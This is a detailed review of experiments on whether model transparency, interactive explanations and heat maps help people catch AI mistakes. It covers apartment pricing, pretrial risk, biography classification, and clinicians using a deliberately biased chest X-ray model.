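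Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had predicted that people would follow the two-feature formula more closely than the eight-feature black box, but they found no significant difference. Participants estimated prices far more accurately with a model than without one. They would have been more accurate still if they had not adjusted the model's prices, which were off by an average of about $180,000 on these apartments.

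Across both model sizes, people who saw the formula gave prices further from the model's than people who saw the black box did. The difference was statistically significant but only about $12,000.

### Results on the odd apartments

On the three-bathroom apartment, the formula had the opposite effect from what the researchers expected. People who saw the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average, almost exactly the model's price. The other three groups' averages ranged from $1.25 million to $1.38 million. Overall, people who saw a formula stayed significantly closer to the model's mistaken price than people who saw a black box.

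People who saw the formula followed the model a little less on typical apartments, where it was fairly reliable, and more on the unusual apartments where it was badly wrong. Both differences reduce the detection gap, whereas a useful disclosure would increase it.

The two-bathroom apartment had a real price, so the researchers could measure accuracy. People who had a model priced it less accurately than people who had none, and people who saw a formula did worse than those who saw a black box. Yet the distance between people's estimates and the model's price did not differ significantly between the groups. Both results are possible because the distance is the same whether an estimate is $100,000 above the model's price or $100,000 below it, although only the lower estimate corrects the model's overpricing. In their last experiment, the researchers switched to a measure that shows whether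 an estimate is above or below the model's price.

People from elsewhere in America may find Manhattan prices so strange that they can't tell when a model is wrong. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, which made each bathroom worth $35,000. This time they predicted in advance that seeing the formula would make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, especially for the stranger apartment.

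The results were much the same. For the three-bathroom apartment, which the model priced at about $150,000, people with the two-feature formula gave an average of $146,000, while the other groups' averages ranged from $122,000 to $136,000. As before, people with a formula also priced the two-bathroom apartment less accurately. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment because the researchers had predicted the direction of the results, but they used the same two apartments, both of which involved the same feature. The result might have been different if the model had underpriced an unusual apartment or mispriced one because of its location.

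### Giving an estimate before seeing the model

In the third experiment, 999 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard that there was a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw the model's price and their own earlier estimate, and gave a final answer. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a common measure of how far people move towards a recommendation:

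weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a model's price of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

The formula's disadvantage disappeared in this experiment, as people who saw it corrected the model on both odd apartments about as much as people who saw a black box. On the typical apartments, they gave the model's price a weight of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the two-feature black box and 0.60 for the eight-feature one. The preregistered comparison, between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box, was not significant. When the two model sizes are combined, however, people gave significantly more weight to the model's price if they could see the formula. The formula may have helped a little, since people who saw it relied on the model more for typical apartments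 and no more for odd ones.

Results from other studies are mixed on whether transparency makes people follow a model more. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) also had people give their own answers first. Their 1,511 participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Neither general explanations of the model nor explanations specific to the couple reliably increased the weight participants gave to the AI's prediction. Learning the real outcome after each prediction had a larger and more reliable effect.

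In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), by contrast, people who saw how a forecasting model worked adjusted its forecasts the least and had the lowest error. Neither study was designed to test whether people would still defer to the model on a case it handles badly.

The researchers changed several things at once, any of which could explain why estimating first removed the disadvantage. Participants looked at each apartment without the model, never had to guess the model's price, and had their own first estimate on the screen when they gave their final one. They also practised on three apartments instead of ten, without the model.

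### A message about the unusual layout

The fourth experiment tested whether drawing attention to the odd apartments would help. Its 800 participants used only the two-feature model; half saw its formula and half saw it as a black box. They priced five typical apartments, then an odd one, another typical one and a second odd one. They did not have to guess the model's price. One odd apartment was the three-bathroom apartment from before, and the other was even stranger, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

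For half the participants, a message in red appeared with each odd apartment, warning of "an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms" and asking them to take this into account. The average estimates were:

| Three-bathroom apartment | Model's price | Formula, no message | Black box, no message | Formula, message | Black box, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5m | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
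| 350 square feet | $1.1m | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

Without the message, people with the formula priced both apartments about $110,000 higher than people with the black box. With the message, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and shrank to $50,000 for the smaller one. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but it was nearly half the original, so the message may not have removed the disadvantage entirely. The message also lowered the estimates of people with the black box, by $50,000 and $80,000.

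These corrections were probably much too small. The real one-bedroom apartment in the earlier experiments, which had two bathrooms and slightly more space than the larger of these two apartments, sold for $649,000. A third bathroom would hardly double its value. Even people who were shown the message probably overpriced the 726-square-foot apartment by hundreds of thousands of dollars, because they knew something was unusual but didn't know how much to discount the model's price.

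The message seemed to affect the right cases. Judging by the published histograms, all four groups gave similar estimates for the typical apartment shown between the two unusual ones. So the message doesn't seem to have made people distrust the model in general, though a disclaimer about the whole model might well have.

But the test made it easy for a warning to work. The researchers chose the odd apartments themselves and never put the message on an ordinary one, so participants saw no false alarms that could have taught them to ignore it. They also told participants what was odd about the apartment and asked them to act on it, so some may simply have been following instructions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to find outliers, and other researchers have since tested automatic warnings, which are inevitably wrong sometimes.

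### Overload, anchoring or learning from the model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons why the formula made people worse at correcting mistakes. One is information overload, by which they mean visual clutter rather than strain on memory. With more numbers on the screen, people may have been less likely to notice that an apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom.

The other reason is anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number that a person has already seen. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's price while they gave their final estimates. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed the model's price accurately, so their guess for the three-bathroom apartment was very high. Those with a black box seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower, which may have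 pulled their estimates towards a more sensible price. If so, part of the black box's advantage came from people's false belief about the model rather than from their noticing its mistake.

Anchoring on these guesses can't be the whole explanation. The fourth experiment had no guessing step, and people with the formula still did worse when they had no message.

Overload fits the success of the message, which drew attention to features that people had overlooked. It fits less well with the estimates for the three-bathroom apartment. People who saw eight numbers should have been the most likely to miss the mistake, but in the first two experiments, people who saw only two gave estimates that were, on average, closest to the model's price. The eight-number display did the most harm on typical apartments, where people who saw it made the least accurate guesses about the model and gave the least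 accurate prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues can still explain the whole pattern by combining overload with anchoring, but they collected no data on what people looked at or thought about, so they couldn't check either part directly.

Other research on overload mostly measures outcomes other than missed mistakes. In *Explanations that backfire*, 573 people judged explanations of AI systems used in medicine and criminal justice, and simple explanations raised trust and understanding more than detailed ones. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that the most complex explanations increased mental demand in a breast-cancer task, but mental demand is different from the visual clutter that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had in mind. People also may not read explanations closely enough for the detail to overload them. In *Can AI Explanations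 Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), the researchers had assumed that participants read every explanation in detail, but found that they didn't. In the apartment experiments, though, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output so much better that many of them must have used it.

A third explanation is that people learned from the formula. Someone who has seen $350,000 beside "bathrooms" for twenty apartments may start to believe that a bathroom is worth $350,000. The model's price for the three-bathroom apartment would then look right to her because she is applying the same rule.

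A small pilot study for the third experiment supports this idea. For each apartment, participants gave an estimate, saw the model and its price, and then revised their estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula soon began to give first estimates that were closer to the model's. The researchers suspected that these people had absorbed the formula's numbers, and redesigned the experiment to prevent this, which may be one reason the formula then did no harm.

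Similarly, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), in *Expl(AI)ned*, found that showing people how an AI weighed the information behind each prediction changed how they weighed it themselves. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that people can learn what drives demand for rental bikes from a transparent model. The 141 participants who saw such a model had a slightly lower average error than the 139 who saw a black box (108.8 against 115.9), although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Learning from a model is useful when its rule is sound but harmful when the rule is wrong for the case at hand, because the user loses the independent judgement that might have caught the mistake. *Don't Be Fooled*, an experiment with 160 people, likewise reports that incorrect explanations can misinform users.

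Learning explains why two numbers did more harm than eight, since two are easier to absorb. It also explains why the formula still did harm without the guessing step. The message's success is consistent with learning, because people told that an apartment is unusual have a reason to doubt that the usual rule applies. Overload may also have contributed, but learning seems at least as plausible a main cause.

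Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose hiding the formula until the user asks for it. This should work if the problem is information overload, but it would come too late if users have already learned the formula. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by showing the formula during practice and removing it before the unusual apartments appear. If people then corrected the model's mistakes as well as black-box users did, that would favour overload.

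General trust is a less likely explanation. In the first experiment, people with the two-feature formula were a quarter of a point more confident in the model's predictions, on a five-point scale, than people with the eight-feature black box. In the replication, confidence did not differ significantly, but the formula again made people worse at correcting the mistake.

### Expertise and the missing training data

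An estate agent would probably know better what a third bathroom is worth, and might have used the formula to catch the mistake. The researchers could see from the formula that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and they used this to invent their odd apartments. As with the hospital markers on chest X-rays, the explanation helped people who were looking for a flaw and knew enough to recognise one. Nobody had asked the participants to look for flaws, and they were doing a short job that paid between $1 and $2.50.

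None of the groups received a provenance disclosure. Such a disclosure could have stated that the models were based on sales between 2013 and 2015, and listed how many one-bedroom apartments in the records had one, two or three bathrooms. The experiments can't show whether this would have worked better than the formula, but they give some reason to doubt it. Before participants in the first experiment reached the three-bathroom apartment, they had seen at least 20 others, none with more than two bathrooms. The screen showed everything they needed to see that this apartment was different, but participants who saw the two-feature formula still gave an average estimate within about $20,000 of the model's price.

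## Interactive explanations on cases unlike the training data

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested people on only two odd apartments. Liu and colleagues kept one kind of case out of a model's training data, then gave each participant ten cases of that kind and ten like the training data. They also tried interactive explanations, which let users change a case and see how the model's prediction changes. They expected people to catch more of the model's mistakes on the unfamiliar cases, and the interactive explanations to help.

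### How the researchers split the data

Participants completed three tasks. In the pretrial task, they predicted whether a defendant released before trial would miss court or be arrested again, using records of 40,551 American defendants. In the reoffending task, they predicted whether a person would commit another crime within two years, using COMPAS, a dataset of 7,214 defendants made well known by a ProPublica article on machine bias. In the biography task, they read a short online biography and picked the person's profession from a list of five.

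The pretrial model was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over, and the reoffending model only on those aged 26 or over, so younger defendants were unfamiliar cases. The biography model was trained on texts of at least 281 characters, so shorter texts were unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues balanced the right answers in both halves of the test, so the model's lower accuracy on unfamiliar cases didn't come from a change in how common each answer was.

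They chose the cut-offs so that the model would do clearly worse on the unfamiliar cases. For each task, they then made five random draws of 180 familiar and 180 unfamiliar cases and kept the draw with the largest difference in accuracy. In the pretrial task, the model was 11 points less accurate on the unfamiliar cases in this draw, but only 2.6 points less accurate on them in the full test data. When they split the same defendants by sex instead of age, the difference was only 1 point, so a whole group can be missing from the training data without making the model much less accurate.

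Under the cut-offs, a 24-year-old defendant also counts as unfamiliar and a 25-year-old as familiar, although unfamiliarity is usually a matter of degree. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people tend to make similar mistakes on mildly distorted images, but mistakes that vary more from person to person on strongly distorted ones. Averages over all unfamiliar cases may therefore mix different kinds of behaviour.

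### Static and interactive explanations

All three models were linear, meaning they add up a weight for each feature or word. The static explanation coloured each of a defendant's seven features pink or blue, depending on which answer the feature supported. In biographies, it highlighted the ten most important words. The interactive version also listed the weights. Users could change a defendant's age or number of past arrests with a slider, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

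Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 people on Mechanical Turk for each task and divided them into six groups of 216. Participants first practised on five or six examples, learned the right answer to each, and took a short quiz on which features favoured which answer. One group had no AI at any point and practised on only two examples. Two groups saw explanations during practice, static for one group and interactive for the other, but saw no predictions in the test. The other three groups saw predictions with explanations both in practice and in the test. No group saw predictions without explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

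Liu (2024), in *Empowering Humans with Machines*, a dissertation that includes the experiment, gives these accuracies:

| Cases | Model | People without AI | People with static explanations | People with interactive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial, familiar | 67.2% | 60.9% | 61.5% | 60.7% |
| Pretrial, unfamiliar | 56.1% | 55.9% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Reoffending, familiar | 66.1% | 60.0% | 58.6% | 59.4% |
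| Reoffending, unfamiliar | 56.7% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| Biographies, familiar | 83.9% | 63.5% | 73.4% | 72.4% |
| Biographies, unfamiliar | 76.7% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 72.8% |

The last two columns show groups that had the same kind of explanation in practice and in the test. On familiar cases, people working with a model were always less accurate than the model alone, which is a common result. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, most human-AI teams were also less accurate than the AI, which was right 80% of the time.

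On unfamiliar cases, people performed nearly as well as the model. Liu and colleagues compared each participant with the model on the same cases, since each participant saw a random selection. People given static explanations trailed the pretrial model by 6.2 points on older defendants and matched it on younger ones. In the biography task, they trailed by 9.9 points on long texts and 2.8 on short ones.

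### Two readings of the smaller gap

People may have caught up with the model on unfamiliar cases because they noticed those cases and relied on it less, or only because the model did worse while people went on as before. Liu and colleagues point out that the accuracy figures alone are compatible with both explanations. The model's help clearly made people more accurate only in the biography task, where those who had it did about as well on unfamiliar cases as on familiar ones. In the two tasks about defendants, people with the model's help were less accurate on unfamiliar cases, but the model's own accuracy fell further.

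Liu and colleagues therefore measured how often people's answers agreed with the model's. Each cell below gives the percentage agreement when the model was right, then when it was wrong. For the groups that saw no predictions in the test, agreement means how often their answers happened to match what the model would have predicted.

| AI help | Pretrial, familiar | Pretrial, unfamiliar | Reoffending, familiar | Reoffending, unfamiliar | Biographies, familiar | Biographies, unfamiliar |
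|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 / 78 | 74 / 66 | 77 / 72 | 74 / 68 | 71 / 54 | 80 / 39 |
| Static in practice only | 83 / 83 | 75 / 71 | 77 / 75 | 74 / 67 | 70 / 53 | 78 / 44 |
| Static throughout | 85 / 87 | 80 / 75 | 77 / 80 | 80 / 75 | 85 / 63 | 90 / 67 |
| Interactive in practice only | 83 / 86 | 79 / 66 | 77 / 78 | 75 / 61 | 73 / 56 | 79 / 53 |
| Interactive in practice, static in test | 86 / 88 | 81 / 74 | 78 / 83 | 79 / 72 | 84 / 67 | 88 / 67 |
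| Interactive throughout | 86 / 91 | 81 / 77 | 82 / 82 | 79 / 76 | 84 / 66 | 89 / 70 |

In the pretrial task, people who saw static explanations throughout agreed with 87% of the model's wrong predictions about older defendants but 75% of those about younger ones. Liu and colleagues take this lower agreement as a sign that people recognised the model was more likely to be wrong about younger defendants.

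But the judgements of people who had no AI also matched the model's less often when the defendant was young, with the same 12-point drop from 78% to 66%. These people never saw the model's predictions, so doubt about the predictions can't explain their drop. This is the problem with raw agreement rates described earlier.

The overall detection gap, calculated here from agreement, makes the comparison easier. In percentage points, it was:

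| AI help | Pretrial | Reoffending | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 4.3 | −2.1 |
| Static in practice only | 9.6 | 5.7 | −1.2 |
| Static throughout | 7.9 | 0.6 | −3.8 |
| Interactive in practice only | 10.4 | 7.8 | −2.6 |
| Interactive in practice, static in test | 9.0 | 3.5 | −2.3 |
| Interactive throughout | 8.8 | 4.7 | −3.0 |

In eight of the nine comparisons (three per task), the gap was smaller for people who saw predictions and explanations during the test than for people who had the same practice but saw none during the test. If predictions and explanations helped people notice unfamiliar cases, the gap should have been larger for those who saw them.

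In the two tasks about defendants, some narrowing would happen even if people treated all predictions alike. People who saw no predictions disagreed with the model more often on unfamiliar cases, which left more room to move towards it. In the biography task, they disagreed slightly less often on unfamiliar cases, so this can't explain a fall in the gap there. A rough correction is to ask what share of the disagreements disappeared when people could see the prediction:

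share moved = (agreement with prediction shown − agreement without) / (100 − agreement without)

With static explanations, this share was 15% on familiar cases and 16% on unfamiliar ones in the pretrial task, 7% and 23% in the reoffending task, and 40% and 51% for biographies. For groups with interactive explanations throughout, it was 24% and 21% in the pretrial task, 21% and 26% for reoffending, and 38% and 43% for biographies. People who noticed that cases were unfamiliar should have moved towards the model less on them, but in five of the six comparisons people moved more.

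The results were worst for the biographies. With static explanations, seeing the model's prediction raised agreement with wrong answers from 53% to 63% on long biographies, but from 44% to 67% on short ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people turn to the model because a short text leaves them unsure. If so, the short length that made these biographies unlike the training data also made people rely on the model more.

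The agreement figures therefore favour the second reading, in which the model became worse and people didn't notice. Even without AI, people were less accurate on younger defendants and more accurate on short biographies, but this reflects a change in how hard the cases were for them, not in how they treated the model's advice. The differences between groups are mostly small, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the detection gap differed between groups, so a weak effect in either direction remains possible.

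Participants also had little to gain from noticing that a case was unlike the training data. On the unfamiliar pretrial cases, people without AI were right 55.9% of the time and the model 55.0%, so someone who spotted every young defendant and ignored the model would have gained about one point. On the unfamiliar short biographies, the same strategy would have lost eight points, because the model was still much more accurate than people. A test in which people clearly beat the model on unfamiliar cases would be more likely to show an accuracy gain from detecting them.

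### More useful but no more accurate

Interactive explanations made people more likely to find the AI's help useful in the pretrial and reoffending tasks. In the pretrial task, 83% of people with interactive explanations said the help they got during the test was useful, compared with 63% of those with static explanations throughout. The figures were 81% and 52% for reoffending, and 77% and 74% for biographies, where the difference was not significant.

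Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over static ones in any task, on either kind of case, and did not significantly reduce agreement with wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, the group with interactive explanations throughout agreed with wrong predictions more than any other group, for both older and younger defendants. Asking users whether the interface helped would have led a developer to the wrong conclusion.

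Before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues watched over video as 15 people used the interfaces and thought aloud. Some ignored the interactive controls, while others used them at length. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." People tended to reject a prediction when its explanation clashed with their intuitions. For example, the pretrial model treated a drug offence as a sign that a defendant would break the terms of release, and one participant disagreed because they considered drug offences minor. Judging predictions this way tests whether the explanation sounds plausible, but the same plausible explanation can accompany predictions for a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old.

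Liu and colleagues also worry that interactive explanations reinforce biases. They asked participants to name the three features that most influenced their own predictions. In the pretrial task, age made up 6.4% of the choices among people who used interactive explanations and 3.6% among people who saw only static ones. In the reoffending task, race made up 11.6% and 7.9%, respectively. People who used interactive explanations also chose past convictions less often in the pretrial task, even though these were among the best predictors.

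The evidence for bias is suggestive at most. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that race was one of the three features most closely related to the right answer in the reoffending data, so people may have learned this association from the model instead of relying on prejudice. More attention to age could even have helped, because the younger defendants were unfamiliar due to their age. But the groups that used interactive explanations showed no clear sign of using age in this way.

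### What participants knew about the training data

The instructions covered the task, the practice examples and the final survey, but did not tell participants that the models had been trained only on older defendants or longer biographies. The interactive display let people change a defendant's age and see the effect on the prediction, but it did not show the youngest age in the training data.

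The experiment was a fairly hard test of output explanations, and people who had only explanations did not detect the unfamiliar cases. It did not test provenance disclosure, since no comparison group received one. Liu later wrote in the dissertation that people need to be told about such shifts in the data. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) examined how people rely on a model when they know that the data have shifted.

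A disclosure would have been much easier to use in some of these tasks than in others. "This model was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over" is simple to apply when the defendant's age is on the screen. A limit of 281 characters would be harder to apply because few people could tell at a glance whether a biography has 270 characters or 290. Even with the age limit, participants would not have known how much accuracy the model lost. The loss could be 11 points, as in the cases they saw, or 2.6, as in the full data, and a user who distrusted the model equally in both situations would be badly calibrated in at least one.

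A fair comparison would need groups that see predictions alone, predictions with explanations, predictions with a provenance disclosure, and predictions with both. Liu and colleagues propose a kind of case-level warning for future interfaces, in which software detects unfamiliar cases and shows users how similar each case is to the training data.

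## Heat maps shown to clinicians using a biased model

Hospital clinicians using a badly biased model have much more to gain from noticing a problem than participants in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, who had little to gain from spotting unfamiliar cases. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) deliberately built such models and tested whether heat maps helped clinicians notice that something was wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration had hoped they would, and had asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians could review it.

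The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, they read vignettes (short case histories) of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs no longer supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. To identify the cause, participants judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

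The first two vignettes came without AI predictions and provided a baseline. The next six included predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

### Three built-in biases

Each participant saw only one of three kinds of bias. The trial's registry entry, reproduced in MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes them. One model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the researchers had applied a processing filter to the X-ray. For the other two diagnoses, participants saw the standard model's predictions.

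The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the heat maps from a biased pneumonia model. The team had trained the model to predict age but presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia detector. On the X-ray of a patient without pneumonia, its heat map highlighted the bones, which become less dense with age, rather than the lungs. The standard model's heat map for a patient with pneumonia highlighted part of a lung.

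Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that the team thought the biased models' heat maps were obviously wrong and expected participants to notice. The registered hypothesis was only that heat maps would restore part of the accuracy lost because of the biased models.

### Accuracy with and without the heat maps

Accuracy is the share of all three judgements that participants got right:

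| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – | – |
| Standard model, no heat maps | 75.9% | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model, heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model, no heat maps | 61.7% | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Without heat maps, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. The drop was probably larger for the affected diagnosis, since only one of the three predictions for each patient was biased. If participants did as well as usual on the other two, their accuracy on the biased one fell by about 34 percentage points. Most of the loss was in specificity, the share of absent diseases that clinicians correctly ruled out. This fits the design, because a model that always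 predicts pneumonia in old patients is wrong only about those who don't have it.

The biased model reduced accuracy by 2.3 points less among participants with heat maps than among those without them (the rounded figures in the table give 2.2). The 95% confidence interval for this difference ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have had no effect, slightly increased the loss, or removed almost two-thirds of the 11.3-point loss. The interval implies a standard error of about 2.5 points. With that standard error, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the true benefit is about 7 points, so this one could easily have missed a modest benefit. It is much less plausible that the heat maps removed the whole loss, because participants who had them were still clearly less accurate than at baseline.

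The heat maps also raised accuracy by 1.5 points with the standard model. If participants had used the maps mainly to catch the bias, the benefit should have been much larger when the maps highlighted bone than when they highlighted lung. The two estimates are too close and too uncertain to suggest such a difference.

### Biased models and unfamiliar cases

A model could be biased about 80-year-olds even if its training data included many of them. Jenna Wiens, one of the trial's senior researchers, gives the example of data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model could learn from these data that women are at lower risk, even if half of the training patients were women. Disclosing the training patients' sex would look reassuring, and software that compares new patients with the training data would not flag women as unfamiliar.

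For the clinician, however, the two situations are similar. In both, the model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy for a particular group of patients, and its output may look normal. The COPD bias most resembles an unfamiliar case, because image processing can differ between hospitals and even between departments, as at Mount Sinai.

In one respect, the trial was probably easier than real unfamiliar cases, because its heat maps were conspicuously wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined what maps look like when a network simply moves to another hospital. They trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH and tested them at the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings they flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

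To score how plausible each map was, they calculated its enrichment:

enrichment = share of the highlighting inside the chest region / share of the image that the region covers

An enrichment of 1 means the highlighting is spread evenly over the picture. For the more accurate of the two networks, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct flags and false alarms. Enrichment distinguished correct flags from false alarms with an AUC of 0.48 at the NIH and 0.49 at Stanford, no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.62 in Hanoi, but the network's own confidence did better at all three sites.

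Enrichment would also have been an unreliable warning signal. After Chapagai and colleagues accounted for confidence, concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany errors at the NIH, but more likely to accompany correct flags in Hanoi. Adding enrichment to a detector calibrated at the NIH therefore made it worse in Hanoi. The researchers think much of this reversal came from differences in which diseases the network flagged at each site.

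A confident false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles the disease, so the map highlights that area. The map shows where the evidence for the network's disease score is, but it isn't a second opinion, because in this network the values in the full map add up to that score, apart from a fixed offset and a scaling factor.

A clinician also could not safely reject an output because the map points to the wrong place. At Stanford, for 31% of the findings that the network correctly flagged, the map's brightest point fell outside the area radiologists had outlined. Chapagai and colleagues did not test human readers, who might learn more from a map than how much of it falls on the chest. But if clinicians make little use of maps that highlight bone, they are unlikely to do better with maps that highlight the lungs.

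### What the participants knew

Clinicians can recognize a heat map over the bones as a warning only if they know that models can learn irrelevant patterns. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of the trial's participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and only 31.6% had used clinical decision support tools. Some may have taken a strange map as a sign that the model had found something they had missed. Similarly, in the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, only people warned about shortcuts clearly rejected the faulty model.

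Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were younger than average and that other clinicians might understand the maps better. Radiologists, for example, spend much more time looking at X-rays. The survey also lacked the pressures of a hospital ward. In an editorial published with the trial, Rohan Khera and colleagues argued that lack of time would probably make such errors worse.

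The trial did not test provenance disclosure. Each of its six groups saw one of the three biases, with or without heat maps, and nobody was told how the researchers had trained or tested the models. Test results broken down by age would have exposed the pneumonia bias, because the model raised a false alarm for every patient of 80 or over who didn't have the disease. Participants knew each patient's age, so they could easily have applied this information. The X-ray filter bias would have been harder to deal with, because a clinician may not be able to tell that an image has been filtered. The trial does not show whether participants would have used a breakdown of test results if they had received one.

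### The best evidence that heat maps help

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, obtained much better results in two preregistered experiments. In the first, 48 factory workers at Siemens inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score for each picture, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. The results were:

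| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 13.6% | 3.1% | 42.3% | 49.2% |

The gains in accuracy, 7.7 and 4.7 points, were both statistically significant. With heat maps, factory workers followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is what an explanation should achieve. Radiologists followed it more in both cases. The difference between how often they followed right and wrong predictions grew only from 30.1 to 32.9 points, so most of the change was a general increase in reliance, which improved their accuracy because the AI was usually right.

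*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites the radiologists' result as evidence that heat maps help users tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. It quotes Senoner and colleagues' summary of their experiments, which states that experts with heat maps overruled more of the AI's mistakes. The factory workers did, but the radiologists overruled fewer, rejecting 50.8% of the wrong predictions with heat maps and 57.7% without.

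Neither figure is very reliable, because the AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five pictures in each experiment. In the radiologists' experiment, its errors were two missed lesions and three false alarms.

Heat maps suited the factory task because they highlighted places where a board differed from a faultless one, and a worker who looked there could often see for herself whether a component was missing. Looking again at a shadow on an X-ray is less likely to show a clinician what it is. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, found a similar limit. One type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions for errors but did not help them judge the AI's overall reasoning.

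Senoner and colleagues also didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was. Radiologists without heat maps rejected more than a quarter of its correct predictions, and stating its accuracy might have prevented some of those rejections. Neither experiment compared familiar with unfamiliar cases.

Senoner and colleagues suggest that an earlier experiment found a smaller benefit, 1.5 points, because its participants also saw a systematically biased model, which may have lowered their trust. The description and figure match the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. But if the strange heat maps had made clinicians warier, the clinicians should have followed the biased model noticeably less, and there was little sign of that.

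### Other studies of clinicians and image explanations

Reviews find mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images, 37 of which used heat maps or related methods. Explanations raised trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it and improved decisions in 23 of the 34 that measured them.

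The second count is weaker evidence for explanations than it looks, because some of the improvement came from the AI's predictions. In one of the positive studies, by Jin and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes surgeons made to their decisions after seeing an explanation were for the worse.

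Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies in their review as having a low risk of bias, and 33 of the 51 had ten or fewer clinicians. The review also omits the trials by Jabbour and Senoner, which are larger than nearly all the studies it includes. In one of the eight low-risk studies, Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast-cancer model, and the clinicians' accuracy fell as the detail increased. In another, 45 emergency doctors received AI predictions with heat maps during routine work with COVID-19 patients and did not change their diagnoses.

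Only six of the review's 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a wrong model. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm (Bergomi et al., 2025), ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time, and according to the review they did so even on cases the researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses. That figure pools several kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

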